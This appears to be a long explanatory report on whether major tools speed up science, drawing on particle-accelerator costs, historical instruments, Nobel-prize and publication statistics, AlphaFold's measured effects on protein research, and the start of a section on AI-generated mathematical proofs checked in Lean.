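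Zimmermann calculates that the cost per GeV of collision energy fell 200-fold between CERN's first large accelerator, in 1959, and the LHC. But collision energy rose by a factor of nearly 1,900, so the total cost still grew about tenfold. Without better designs, such energies would have been unaffordable. *The International Linear Collider* (2007) recounts that Enrico Fermi imagined a fixed-target accelerator encircling the Earth and, by extending the trends of the early 1950s, estimated that it would be built in 1994 for $170 billion. The LHC exceeds the collision energy he had in mind at a small fraction of that cost.

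Shiltsev (2014), in *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators*, fitted a simple formula to 17 large machines, built or proposed. For a proton collider with superconducting magnets, the cost in billions of 2014 dollars is about

2√(L/10) + 2√E + 2√(P/100)

where L is the length of tunnel in kilometres, E is the collision energy in thousands of GeV and P is the electrical power in megawatts. A 100,000 GeV machine with 100 km of tunnel and 400 megawatts comes to 6.3 + 20 + 4, or about $30 billion, give or take 30%. Multiplying length, energy and power by ten multiplies the cost by only 3.2. But if reach depends on the logarithm of energy, each equal step forward costs 3.2 times as much as the last, and taking one step per decade requires budgets to grow by 12% a year indefinitely.

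Governments have sometimes refused to pay. In 1993, after construction had begun, the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which would have reached 40,000 GeV. Its estimated cost had risen to $11.8 billion. CERN faced similar resistance and had to shed about 800 permanent staff to afford the LHC, according to Canelli (2026) in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*.

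### The argument over a successor

On 22 May 2026, CERN's Council named the electron–positron Future Circular Collider (FCC-ee) as its preferred next machine, which would occupy a new 91 km circular tunnel. CERN aims to decide by 2028 whether to build it (CERN, 2026). It would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs, about $19 billion, and produce its first data around 2045 (*If CERN can come up with the requisite billions*, Physics Today, 2026). CERN's current collider, the LHC, shut down in the summer of 2026 for an upgrade and should run again from 2030 to 2041.

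The FCC-ee's collisions would reach at most 365 GeV, below the energy record. It would make about 2.7 million Higgs bosons over 15 years, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). The LHC can make more than that in a year, but its collisions produce so much debris that physicists can't measure the bosons as precisely. The same tunnel could later hold a proton collider of 85,000 to 100,000 GeV, in the mid-2070s at the earliest. That would be roughly seven times the LHC's energy, about 65 years after the LHC started.

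Money is the main obstacle to CERN's proposed collider. Germany, CERN's largest funder, called the project "not affordable" in 2024, according to Research Professional News' *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project* (2024). Private donors have pledged $1 billion, and in October 2026 CERN's director-general, Mark Thomson, was still appealing to European governments not to retreat, as WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) reports. China has left a similar collider out of its plan for 2026–30, and its physicists hope to join CERN's instead.

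In *The Future Circular Collider is unduly risky*, the historian and physicist Michael Riordan calls for a cheaper alternative and doubts that countries outside CERN will pay the hoped-for third of the cost, since they paid under 12% of the LHC's. An electron collider in the LHC's tunnel would cost less than €5 billion, but it could reach only 240 GeV, too little to make pairs of top quarks. A smaller version of the FCC-ee would save only about 15%, because digging the tunnel accounts for over a third of the cost.

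Another group wants to collide muons instead of electrons or protons. Muons have no known parts but are 200 times heavier than electrons, so they radiate over a billion times less energy when their path bends. Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev (2026), in *Muon Collider*, argue that a 10,000 GeV muon ring only 11 km in circumference could match a proton collider of 100,000 GeV or more. But muons at rest decay in about two millionths of a second, so the machine must collect, cool and accelerate them almost at once. Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev see no fundamental barrier to a muon collider and aim for the middle of the century, but nobody has built one yet.

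### Why there have been fewer surprises since the 1970s

Until the mid-1970s, accelerators regularly led to discoveries that few physicists had expected. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch found a slight difference in how matter and antimatter behave, and in 1975 Martin Perl found the tau, a third and much heavier relative of the electron. Theorists had predicted the W and Z bosons, the top quark and the Higgs boson before experiments found them.

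This is partly because the theory improved. The Standard Model, which describes the known particles and all the forces between them except gravity, was largely in place by the mid-1970s. Physicists used it to predict roughly how heavy the W and Z would be, and CERN converted an existing accelerator to look for them. A successful prediction makes a discovery quicker and less surprising, so a lack of surprise doesn't by itself mean slower progress. But experiments can still find unknown particles even when there is a good theory of the known ones.

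Cost partly explains the absence of surprises. If surprises were spread evenly over each tenfold rise in energy, the slower growth in energy between the Tevatron and the LHC would by itself have made them about 2.6 times rarer per year. Canelli thinks the Texas collider would probably have found the Higgs boson years earlier and might have found phenomena that remain out of reach.

There may also be few new particles to find at the energies accelerators can reach. The LHC raised the collision energy sevenfold and has found dozens of new combinations of known quarks, but no new elementary particle apart from the Higgs boson, although many theorists had expected several. The Standard Model is still incomplete, since it doesn't account for dark matter or for why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Two of the biggest surprises since the 1970s came in 1998 from other instruments.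 An underground detector in Japan used neutrinos made by cosmic rays to show that neutrinos have mass, and telescopes showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. No existing theory predicts whether the next surprise for accelerators lies just above the LHC's energy or a million times higher.

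## What the six historical cases share, and whether they are typical

Each lag in the table starts from the first working version of the tool. "Broad change" means a change that reached most of a field, and dating it takes some judgement.

| Tool | Type | Lag to first major finding | Lag to broad change | Complements | Shape of acceleration | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
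| Printing | Work-speeding | 65–90 years (Copernicus) | About 25 years (science professors' pay) | Universities, courts, ways to judge which books to trust | Lasting rise in rate | Fair, but every Italian university city got printing at about the same time |
| Journals | Work-speeding | No finding clearly depended on them | Unknown | Learned societies, trained readers | Probably a lasting rise in rate | Good for access in the twentieth century, weak for 1665 |
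| Telescope | Domain-opening | 17 months (Jupiter's moons) | Over 70 years (more exact star positions) | Better glass and mirrors, theory of gravity | Bursts that became more frequent | Good dates, but the number of astronomers also grew |
| Microscope | Domain-opening | 40–50 years (cells, bacteria) | About 215 years (cell theory), 250 (germ theory) | Better lenses, pure cultures, a theory of disease | Two bursts, far apart | Good dates, disputed causes |
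| X-ray crystallography | Domain-opening, later mostly work-speeding | About 1 year (rock salt) | About 45 years (first protein) | Heavy atoms, computers, pure proteins | Fast growth in structures, then a plateau | Strong for structures, weaker for understanding |
| Accelerators | Domain-opening | 15 months (splitting lithium) | About 45 years (Standard Model) | Detectors, theory, public money | Bursts after new machines, fewer surprises since the 1970s | Good dates, no comparison without accelerators |

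Three of the four domain-opening tools led to a major finding within a year and a half, and these findings needed little besides the tool. Galileo needed no new theory to see that the points of light beside Jupiter moved around it. The broader changes needed things that nobody had yet, such as a way to grow one kind of bacterium or a computer that could add up thousands of waves. An early finding is therefore a poor guide to how soon a tool will change a whole field.

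The two twentieth-century tools each took about 45 years to bring a broad change, while the microscope took more than two centuries. Lags may be getting shorter, but the lag after Gutenberg was shorter still, with professors' pay starting to rise after about 25 years. Von Laue and Lawrence also worked in universities with trained colleagues and research money, which Leeuwenhoek did not have.

### Whether domain-opening tools accelerated science more

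The six cases don't suggest that opening a new domain accelerates science more than speeding up existing work does. Of the six, printing most plausibly caused a lasting rise in the rate of scientific work, although it revealed no new phenomena. The telescope and the microscope opened new domains, but long gaps followed the first discoveries and lasted until somebody improved the instrument or supplied a missing method.

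One reason is that printing and journals served every field, whereas a telescope is useful mainly to astronomers. If science consisted of 100 fields of equal size, a tool that raised output by 10% in all of them would add as much as one that multiplied a single field's output by eleven.

These cases do not show that tools that speed up work are generally better. Printing and journals are on the list because they are the most impressive examples of their kind, and most devices that save researchers time are less impressive. The results are also measured in different units, and nobody knows how to compare the discovery of moons with a doubling of professors' pay. The two kinds of tool also complemented each other. Galileo's and Leeuwenhoek's discoveries both spread through print, so there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

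### Ten tools behind many Nobel Prizes

Six famous successes can't show what a new tool usually does. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, took a much larger sample, all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022. Krauss classed 149 of them, or 28%, as new methods or tools, and named ten tools that researchers had used most in making prizewinning discoveries. Each contributed to at least four later ones:

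- X-ray diffraction (1912)
- the ultracentrifuge, which separates tiny particles by spinning them (1924)
- modern statistics (1925)
- the particle accelerator (1929)
- electrophoresis, which separates molecules by their electric charge (1930)
- the electron microscope (1933)
- partition chromatography, which separates the substances in a mixture (1941)
- nuclear magnetic resonance, which probes atomic nuclei with magnetic fields (1946)
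- the maser, forerunner of the laser (1954)
- PCR, which makes millions of copies of a piece of DNA (1985)

X-ray diffraction and accelerators are both on the list of ten tools, so at least two of the six historical cases are far from typical. Nobel Prizes were awarded for nine of the ten tools themselves, all except statistics. Those nine are only 6% of the 149 prizewinning methods and tools, which are a tiny fraction of everything researchers have invented.

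The choice of ten is slightly arbitrary. Krauss included PCR partly as a recent example and left out the particle detector, a borderline case, to make room. Nine of the ten date from 1912 to 1954, but older tools have had more time to contribute to later prizes, so this doesn't show that toolmaking has declined. The dates are also debatable. Krauss dates the accelerator to 1929, although Lawrence and Livingston first got one to work in January 1931. Using 1929 lengthens the lag between the accelerator and the splitting of lithium from 15 months to about three years.

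The list includes both types of tool. The electron microscope and X-ray diffraction opened new domains. PCR mostly made DNA analysis faster and easier, and statistics mainly helps researchers get more out of data they could already collect. Krauss credits PCR with a part in ten major discoveries, so a tool evidently doesn't have to show people something they could never have seen before to succeed on this scale.

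Six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop, in 2025 prices. Krauss takes this as a sign that resourceful researchers can make great advances with little money. The low cost also means that many people could afford to try, and most of their devices probably led to no advance. Krauss acknowledges that we can see only the methods that reach publication.

### Why prizewinning discoveries can't show a speed-up

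Krauss argues that the likelihood of new discoveries "rises sharply" once somebody develops a major new method or tool. But people call a tool "major" largely because discoveries followed from it, so the claim is nearly true by definition.

An earlier study has a similar difficulty. In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) compiled 761 major discoveries: the 533 that won Nobel Prizes and 228 others from seven books that each list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. Every Nobel-winning discovery relied on what Krauss calls a sophisticated method or instrument. That definition covers anything from particle accelerators to mathematics, so it includes Roger Penrose's proof about black holes.

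If every discovery used a tool, there are no discoveries made without tools for comparison. Nor does it follow that most tools produce discoveries. Suppose inventors build 1,000 new instruments and 20 of them lead to one famous discovery each. All 20 discoveries came from new instruments, but only 2% of the new instruments led to one.

The timing of discoveries is better evidence. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries, about one in six of which involved a reported moment of luck. It argues that these lucky finds came shortly after a new tool appeared, when researchers first used it, and that others with the same tool could have made them. The near-simultaneous telescope observations of sunspots fit this account, though the study still leaves out tools that never led to a discovery.

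Another weakness of prizes as a measure of pace is that their number is nearly fixed. The Nobel committees award at most one prize per subject each year, shared by no more than three people. The 533 discoveries amount to about 4.4 a year. If science had become ten times as productive, the committees would still have awarded about the same number of prizes. A list of Nobel Prizes can therefore show which tools contributed to celebrated work, but not whether such work became more frequent.

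### The growing share of papers about methods

Ordinary papers have no such limit on their number. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The rise of methods-driven science*, studied 3.1 million papers in the natural sciences, medicine, engineering and agriculture. They estimate that the share of methods papers, which mainly introduce a new technique, algorithm or instrument, rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. They found the increase at every citation level they examined, not only among famous papers.

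To sort so many papers, they trained a statistical classifier on ten pairs of journals. Each pair matched a methods journal, such as *Nature Methods*, with a general journal of similar subject and reputation. The classifier learned which words in titles and abstracts distinguish the two, and it sorted about 94% of papers from these journals correctly. It may be less accurate on other journals, where many papers both introduce a method and use it to make a discovery.

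Among the most cited 1% of papers, the share of methods papers grew by 0.11 percentage points a year until the late 1980s. Between 1988 and 1991 it grew by 3.42 points a year, or about 10 points in all. Krauss and colleagues attribute the change mainly to cheap computers, larger datasets and more work across disciplines, and note that the Human Genome Project began in 1990 and the World Wide Web arrived in 1991.

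The sudden jump may come partly from the database. Liu (2021), in *Caveats for the use of Web of Science Core Collection*, investigated an apparent surge in AI research in the same year, 1991. Web of Science, the database that Krauss and colleagues mainly used, held abstracts for fewer than 1% of scientific articles and reviews published before 1990, 9.7% of those from 1990 and 82.1% of those from 1991. Searches found many more AI papers from 1991 onwards because there was much more text to search. A classifier that had only titles for the 1980s could likewise have missed many methods papers.

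Krauss and colleagues report in their preprint, *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (2026), that they excluded the less than 3% of papers that lacked a title, abstract or date. If that figure is right, missing abstracts can't explain the jump. But by Liu's count, nearly all the papers from the 1980s should have been excluded. Perhaps the two studies used different versions of the database. A second database, Scopus, can't resolve the discrepancy, because Krauss and colleagues consider its coverage comprehensive only from the mid-1990s.

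The difference in timing between fields is evidence against a pure database error. The share began to climb in the late 1980s in the natural sciences and engineering but only in the late 1990s in medicine, whereas the arrival of abstracts should have affected all these fields at once. The gradual rise after 1991 is also less doubtful than the jump, because most papers had abstracts by then.

Even if the share really doubled, researchers may not have made more discoveries, because methods papers measure only the supply of new tools. Munafò and Davey Smith (2026), in *Is scientific reform an unwinnable arms race?*, argue that better methods should in theory speed up the growth of knowledge, but that researchers often use them just to publish more. They describe journals as swamped with manuscripts of little or even negative value.

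### Three centuries of publications

If major tools sped up science as a whole, the long-run growth of publications might show it. According to Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price observed in 1963 that the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. The foreword to *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, a later edition of Price's book, estimates that science grew about 100,000-fold in three centuries. That implies one doubling every 18 years, a slower rate than Price found for journals. Price also expected growth to level off, since science can't absorb an ever larger share of people and money.

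Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases to track the total number of publications from the late seventeenth century to 2018. The total grew by an average of 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. They used a statistical model to identify the years when the growth rate changed, and found four long phases. The last two columns of the table add tools that appeared in each phase.

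| Phase | Yearly growth | Doubling time | New or improved tools | Tools from Krauss's ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | Herschel's large telescopes | 0 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | Reliable compound microscopes, analysis of starlight | 0 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | X-ray crystallography, accelerators, electron microscopes | 8 |
| After 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | Lasers, PCR, personal computers, the web | 2 |

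Small differences in annual growth compound into large ones. Over seventy years, growth of 3.78% a year multiplies the total by about 13, and growth of 5.08% multiplies it by about 32.

The changes in publication growth don't match the arrival of the tools well. Eight of Krauss's ten tools appeared during the slower phase between 1881 and 1952. Growth did pick up after 1952, as it might if those tools took a few decades to affect output, but World War II had also ended and governments were spending far more on research. Publications grew fastest between 1815 and 1881, before any of the ten tools existed.

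Bornmann and colleagues link the changes of pace to industrialisation, economic crises and wars, though they did not test these explanations. With only a few changes and dozens of famous instruments, some instrument will fall near every change by chance, so the timing of the better microscopes of the 1830s is weak evidence that tools were the cause.

The lack of any later change is more informative. The best-fitting model has no change in growth after 1952, despite personal computers, the web and an apparent large increase in new methods. At 5.08% a year, the yearly number of publications rose about sevenfold between 1980 and 2019. If the share of methods papers also doubled, their number rose about fourteenfold. In Britain, which Bornmann and colleagues analysed separately, growth slowed after 1983, from 8.65% a year to 6.42%.

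A smooth curve doesn't rule out every kind of acceleration. A tool that permanently doubled the yearly number of papers would move the curve about 14 years ahead of its old path, but afterwards it would climb at the same percentage rate as before. A temporary increase would be harder still to see. Only a rise in the growth rate would make the curve permanently steeper. Bornmann and colleagues also used the running total of all papers ever published, which reacts slowly. One year's papers make up only about 5% of that total, so a sudden 20% increase in yearly output raises the total by about 1% in the first year.

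The number of papers also depends heavily on how many people write them. Fanelli and Larivière, cited by Bornmann and colleagues, studied more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for the growth in co-authorship, they found that the number of papers per scientist had mostly fallen. The long-run curve therefore mainly reflects how many scientists the world employed. Tools may still have influenced it indirectly, if impressive results persuaded governments and companies to pay for more research.

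### How large gains disappear in the total

Most tools affect too small a part of science to change its total output. The number of protein structures released each year rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2025, but even if every structure had its own paper, those papers would be less than 1% of the millions published each year.

Gains in different fields can also follow one another so regularly that no single gain stands out. Suppose 100 fields each produce one unit of work a year, and each year a new tool raises the output of a different field tenfold. The total climbs by 9 units a year, from 100 to 1,000 over a century. It grows steadily even though every field has gone through a revolution, and without the tools it would not have grown at all. Ekers notes that successive accelerator designs similarly added up to a smooth rise in energy.

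A tool that suits many fields may reach them at different times. Doctors were using randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, in 1948, but Krauss reports that economists didn't adopt them seriously until the early 2000s. Such delays may be common, but *The software space of science* (2026) notes that researchers know remarkably little about how tools spread across science.

Part of a field's gain may also be a loss to other fields, because a new instrument attracts students, money and laboratory space, some of which would otherwise have gone to them. Crystallography could then grow very quickly while total scientific output changed only by the difference between what its new recruits achieved and what they would have achieved in another field.

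Finally, papers vary in how much discovery they contain. Clancy points out in *Science is getting harder* that scientists have strong incentives to publish, so if big discoveries become rarer, they may write more papers about small ones. Better tools can also increase the amount of discovery in each paper, so science can produce more without producing more papers. Kendrew's team spent years on one protein, whereas a modern team may report several structures in a single paper.

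These explanations work well for telescopes and accelerators, which serve a few fields, but less well for computers and the web. Both reached almost every field within a few decades, so their effects should have shown up in many fields at about the same time. The steady growth of publications is some evidence that they did not greatly increase output everywhere, but it is weak because researchers may have used the time they saved to make each paper more thorough.

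## AlphaFold: predicted protein structures and their effect on biology

AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the order of its amino acids, the small molecules that form its chain. Google DeepMind announced the second version in late 2020 and released hundreds of thousands of predictions for free in July 2021. Economists can measure AlphaFold's effects unusually well because it reached a whole field almost at once, and the Protein Data Bank already held a detailed record of that field's output. Most older scientific tools spread over decades, while much else in science was also changing, so their effects are harder to isolate.

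### The protein-folding problem

Cells build proteins by linking 20 kinds of amino acid into chains, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape in a laboratory can still take months or years (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences, while laboratories have solved the structures of only about 130,000 different proteins.

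Most chains fold without instructions from outside, so the sequence should be enough to predict the shape. One obstacle is the number of possible shapes. By one estimate, a chain of 100 amino acids has 10^47, and trying them all at ten trillion a second would take far longer than the age of the universe. Another obstacle, according to Mohnen and Gans (2026) in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, was that no formula for judging a shape's physical plausibility was accurate enough to pick the right one out of many near misses.

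Since 1994, the CASP contest has tested prediction methods every two years on protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the share of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. Through 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level at which the judges considered a prediction as accurate as an experimental structure.

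### How AlphaFold 2 makes a prediction

AlphaFold 2 relies mainly on evidence from evolution. Suppose the 20th and 75th amino acids in a chain touch each other when the protein folds. If a mutation makes one of them bulkier, the protein may work well only if the other becomes smaller. Across thousands of related proteins in different species, these two positions tend to change together, which suggests that they are neighbours.

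A prediction takes five steps:

1. Software searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that each column shows the same position in every relative. It can also add known structures of similar proteins as templates.
2. A neural network sets up a grid with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, which will hold its estimates of how the two are placed relative to each other.
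3. The network repeatedly revises the grid and the aligned sequences in the light of each other. It also compares pairs that share an amino acid, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
4. A second part of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and works out its position and rotation, which gives coordinates for the atoms. The whole process then runs several more times, starting from the previous result.
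5. The network gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well its surroundings would match an experimental structure.

A score above 70 usually means the path of the chain is reliable, and a score above 90 usually means the side groups that stick out from the chain are too. A score below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape. A separate score estimates how accurately the network has placed distant parts of the protein relative to each other.

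DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures released before the end of April 2018. Mohnen and Gans put their number at about 170,000, but the Protein Data Bank did not reach that total until 2020. Its growth suggests that it held about 140,000 at the 2018 cutoff. DeepMind also trained the network on the network's most confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had determined. AlphaFold 2 performs nearly as well without templates, so it isn't simply looking up the structures of similar proteins.

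### AlphaFold in 2026

The free database grew from about 365,000 predictions in July 2021 to more than 200 million a year later. Kellogg Insight calls this a 1,500-fold increase over the proteins that laboratories had characterised, but that figure counts good and bad predictions equally. Before AlphaFold, according to Mohnen and Gans, laboratories had resolved 17% of the amino acids in human proteins and had at least some structural data for about three-quarters of the proteins. Fortune (2022) reports the 17% as a share of human proteins and says that about 36% of the new predictions were of high confidence, but that percentage also refers to amino acids.

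AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and possible drugs. That year, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team, Randolph reported in August 2026 in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*. The database and prediction server are still available, and researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. Biologists have used the predictions in work on a malaria vaccine and on hardier crops.

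### More structures, or the same number?

Hill and Stein found that laboratories deposited structures at the same pace or slightly faster after July 2021, which suggests that predictions had not replaced experiments. They counted 61,638 deposits from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out near-duplicates and structures from the Covid-19 virus. Overall, laboratories also did not turn to proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they solved fell by only about one point.

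Crystallographers used the predictions in their experiments. They usually get around the phase problem by starting from a known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, just under half of the X-ray structures of proteins with no close relative in the archive were solved this way, and afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the reported starting models for these proteins and about 10% for the rest.

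Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, evaluated AlphaFold 2 for the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy. Using 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and structures, they compared changes in output between researchers who used AlphaFold and matched researchers who didn't. Users' experimental activity rose by 45–49%, according to the summary in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the result as over 40% more novel experimental structures. DeepMind supported the evaluation, but the Innovation Growth Lab controlled the methods and the report.

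The main weakness of the estimate is that researchers chose whether to use AlphaFold. Teams about to start ambitious projects have more reason to try it, and matching on past output can't fully correct for differences in their plans. But the estimate is compatible with the steady total. If users produced a fifth of all structures, and 1.45 times as many as they would have without AlphaFold, the total rose by only about 7%.

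Mohnen and Gans compare proteins instead of researchers. For each of 530,495 proteins, they calculated the share of amino acids that AlphaFold predicted with a confidence score of at least 70. They then tested whether experimental work grew faster after 2021 on proteins with higher shares, controlling for features such as length, earlier research and links to disease. The table compares a protein whose amino acids all reached that score with one where none did.

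| Kind of deposit | Estimated effect of full coverage |
|---|---|
| All structures | +41% |
| Further structures of proteins already solved | +64% |
| New shapes of a protein already solved | +41% |
| First structure in a group of similar sequences | −49% |
| Folds new to the archive | −62% |

These figures exaggerate the typical difference because few proteins have no coverage. The estimated difference in all structures is 14% between the top and bottom quarters of proteins by coverage. Some of this difference may also come from researchers shifting effort from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, which would leave total output unchanged. In the raw data, deposits rose most for the proteins with the least coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to better electron microscopes, which helped most with large proteins and membrane proteins. That is plausible, but it means the 41%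 estimate depends heavily on their adjustments.

### Did AlphaFold lead biologists to unfamiliar proteins?

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) concludes from 245,396 structures that AlphaFold made structural biology more adventurous, although the falls in the last two rows suggest the opposite. The share of structures that were novel had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins whose structures AlphaFold predicts well.

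The two studies define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues can count a protein as novel even if it shares 60% of its sequence with one already solved, although proteins that share more than 30% nearly always have the same fold. Laboratories could therefore have studied more new proteins while finding fewer new folds. Sun and colleagues also compare the whole field with a straight-line projection of its past trend, although a falling share has to level off eventually. Mohnen and Gans instead compare proteins within the same year, so they would miss any effect of AlphaFold that increased work on all unsolved proteins equally. Mohnen and Gans also find that first structures of well-predicted proteins were already declining before AlphaFold, so AlphaFold can't have caused the whole decline.

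The evidence is clearer for biologists who use structures but don't solve them. Hill and Stein studied 546,646 proteins, of which about 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Predictions added little for those proteins but a great deal for the rest, so comparing the two groups is a reasonable natural experiment. After 2021, papers about the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to papers about solved ones, and by 35–40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before then. These counts exclude papers about structures themselves.

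The citations are hard to reconcile with such a large effect. A relative rise of 35–40% would mean that AlphaFold led researchers to choose the protein in more than a quarter of the 2024 papers on unsolved proteins, yet at most 3% of those papers cite it. Hill and Stein suggest that many users don't bother to cite it. Some researchers may also have followed up other people's AlphaFold-inspired work, but the gap could also mean that something other than AlphaFold caused part of the rise.

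A second natural experiment avoids some of these problems. AlphaFold made no predictions for chains shorter than 15 amino acids, so Hill and Stein compared proteins with unsolved structures on either side of that limit. Research grew much faster on the proteins with predictions. However, the estimated relative increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to two-hundredfold, so it supports a positive effect but doesn't establish its size.

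Sun and colleagues also find that, among papers using structural information, the share dealing with understudied human genes rose by 29% relative to 2020. AlphaFold may also have widened the range of researchers. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) find in *AI-qualizing Science* that lower-ranked universities gained a larger share of protein papers in top journals.

### Why new drugs have not followed yet

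Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change how it works. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether molecules attach to particular proteins and found no significant shift towards proteins with previously unsolved structures by the end of 2024. The margin of error is wide, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. A later version of the study also finds no significant effect on medical patents between 2019 and 2025, with a rise of 5–10% since, as quoted in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is highly critical of AI companies.

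Hill and Stein doubt that laboratories have already solved the structures of all the useful drug targets, because an American research programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them. They think it more likely that a structure isn't enough to start drug development, since chemists first need evidence that the protein matters in a disease. The number of papers on the links between disease and previously unsolved proteins had risen sharply by 2024, so some of this evidence may be on its way.

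It is too early to expect approved drugs based on AlphaFold's predictions. Researchers published the structure of an important HIV enzyme in 1989, and American regulators approved the first drug based on it six years later, in 1995, after an accelerated review during an emergency. A drug project begun in July 2021 would reach approval in 2027 at that pace, or between 2031 and 2036 if it took the usual 10 to 15 years. Better predictions can help chemists choose and refine a molecule, but they do not shorten the time needed to test it in patients.

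### Which uses open new domains

AlphaFold speeds up research when it predicts a structure that a laboratory could have solved. It also does so when crystallographers use a prediction to interpret their data, although they had been unable to interpret some of those data for years. In the later version of Hill and Stein's study, structural biologists reported spending 40% of their time determining structures, down from 47%, a useful but modest saving.

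Surveys of all the proteins in an organism are harder to classify. By the strict definition, AlphaFold is still speeding up work here, but nobody would have attempted these surveys by experiment, because laboratories would need over 11,000 years to solve 200 million structures at the 2025 rate.

Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a surface protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted a structure for Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. That led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together to recognise Bouncer, and experiments supported the idea. AlphaFold comes closer to opening a new area of study when it predicts structures for proteins that laboratories can't purify or crystallise, but nobody can check those predictions against an experimental structure.

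Protein design is the strongest candidate for a new domain, because it creates proteins that don't exist in nature and so couldn't be discovered with an instrument. Designers reverse the folding problem by choosing a shape, often with the help of a generative model, and using a second network to find sequences that should fold into it. They can then run a predictor such as AlphaFold on each sequence, discard those whose predicted shape doesn't match the intended one, and make the rest in a laboratory. Possible uses include vaccines, industrial enzymes and proteins that break down waste.

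Scientists were designing proteins by computer before they had AI tools for it. In 2003, a team led by David Baker, who won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design, reported a protein with a fold unknown in nature, designed with software based largely on physics. AI has therefore mostly made design faster and more reliable, though some recent designs may have been impossible with the older software.

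### Errors, moving proteins and the need for experiments

AlphaFold's confidence scores are useful but sometimes wrong. In one comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, cited by Hill and Stein, about 10% of the amino acids placed with very high confidence were substantially out of position. Berkeley Lab, whose researchers took part in a comparison with experimental data, describes the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". Structural biologists seem to agree, since only 6% in Hill and Stein's survey said they trust predictions enough to skip experimental checks always or most of the time.

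AlphaFold also tends to predict a single shape, but many proteins change shape as they work, and some have parts that never settle into one. A low confidence score often identifies these parts but doesn't show how they move. AlphaFold 3 helps by including the molecules that a protein binds, and researchers at the Austrian institute ISTA have developed a way to guide AlphaFold with experimental data. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2026 that predicting a protein's changing shapes and how molecules bind to them is still an unsolved problem.

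The need for training data is a more general limit. AlphaFold could not have learned to predict structures without nearly fifty years of deposits in a free public archive. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, tools of this kind suit problems that hold up a field, have a vast number of possible answers and come with enough training data. AlphaFold can predict the structures of many proteins that have no close relative in the archive, so it depends more on the archive as a whole than on a similar structure for each protein.

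Future systems will also learn from the experiments that laboratories choose to do now. Mohnen and Gans warn that if AlphaFold discourages work on unfamiliar folds, its successors will have less data on them. But the same study finds an increase in structures of proteins in new shapes or bound to other molecules, which future systems need to improve on AlphaFold's single, static predictions.

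## AI in mathematics: long-open problems solved

Mathematics is close to the best case for AI in research because mathematicians can settle a question by reasoning alone, and a computer can check whether the reasoning is valid. AI therefore faces few of the physical delays that slow other research, such as the laboratory work biologists still need to confirm what AlphaFold predicts. In 2026 AI systems settled several problems that had been open for decades, and some observers expect similar progress in AI research.

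### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. An author states a theorem using precise definitions, then writes a proof in which every step must follow from definitions, axioms or theorems already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Authors usually build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

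A proof can pass this check and still mislead. If its author had defined "prime number" wrongly, the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about any AI-generated proof in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
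2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

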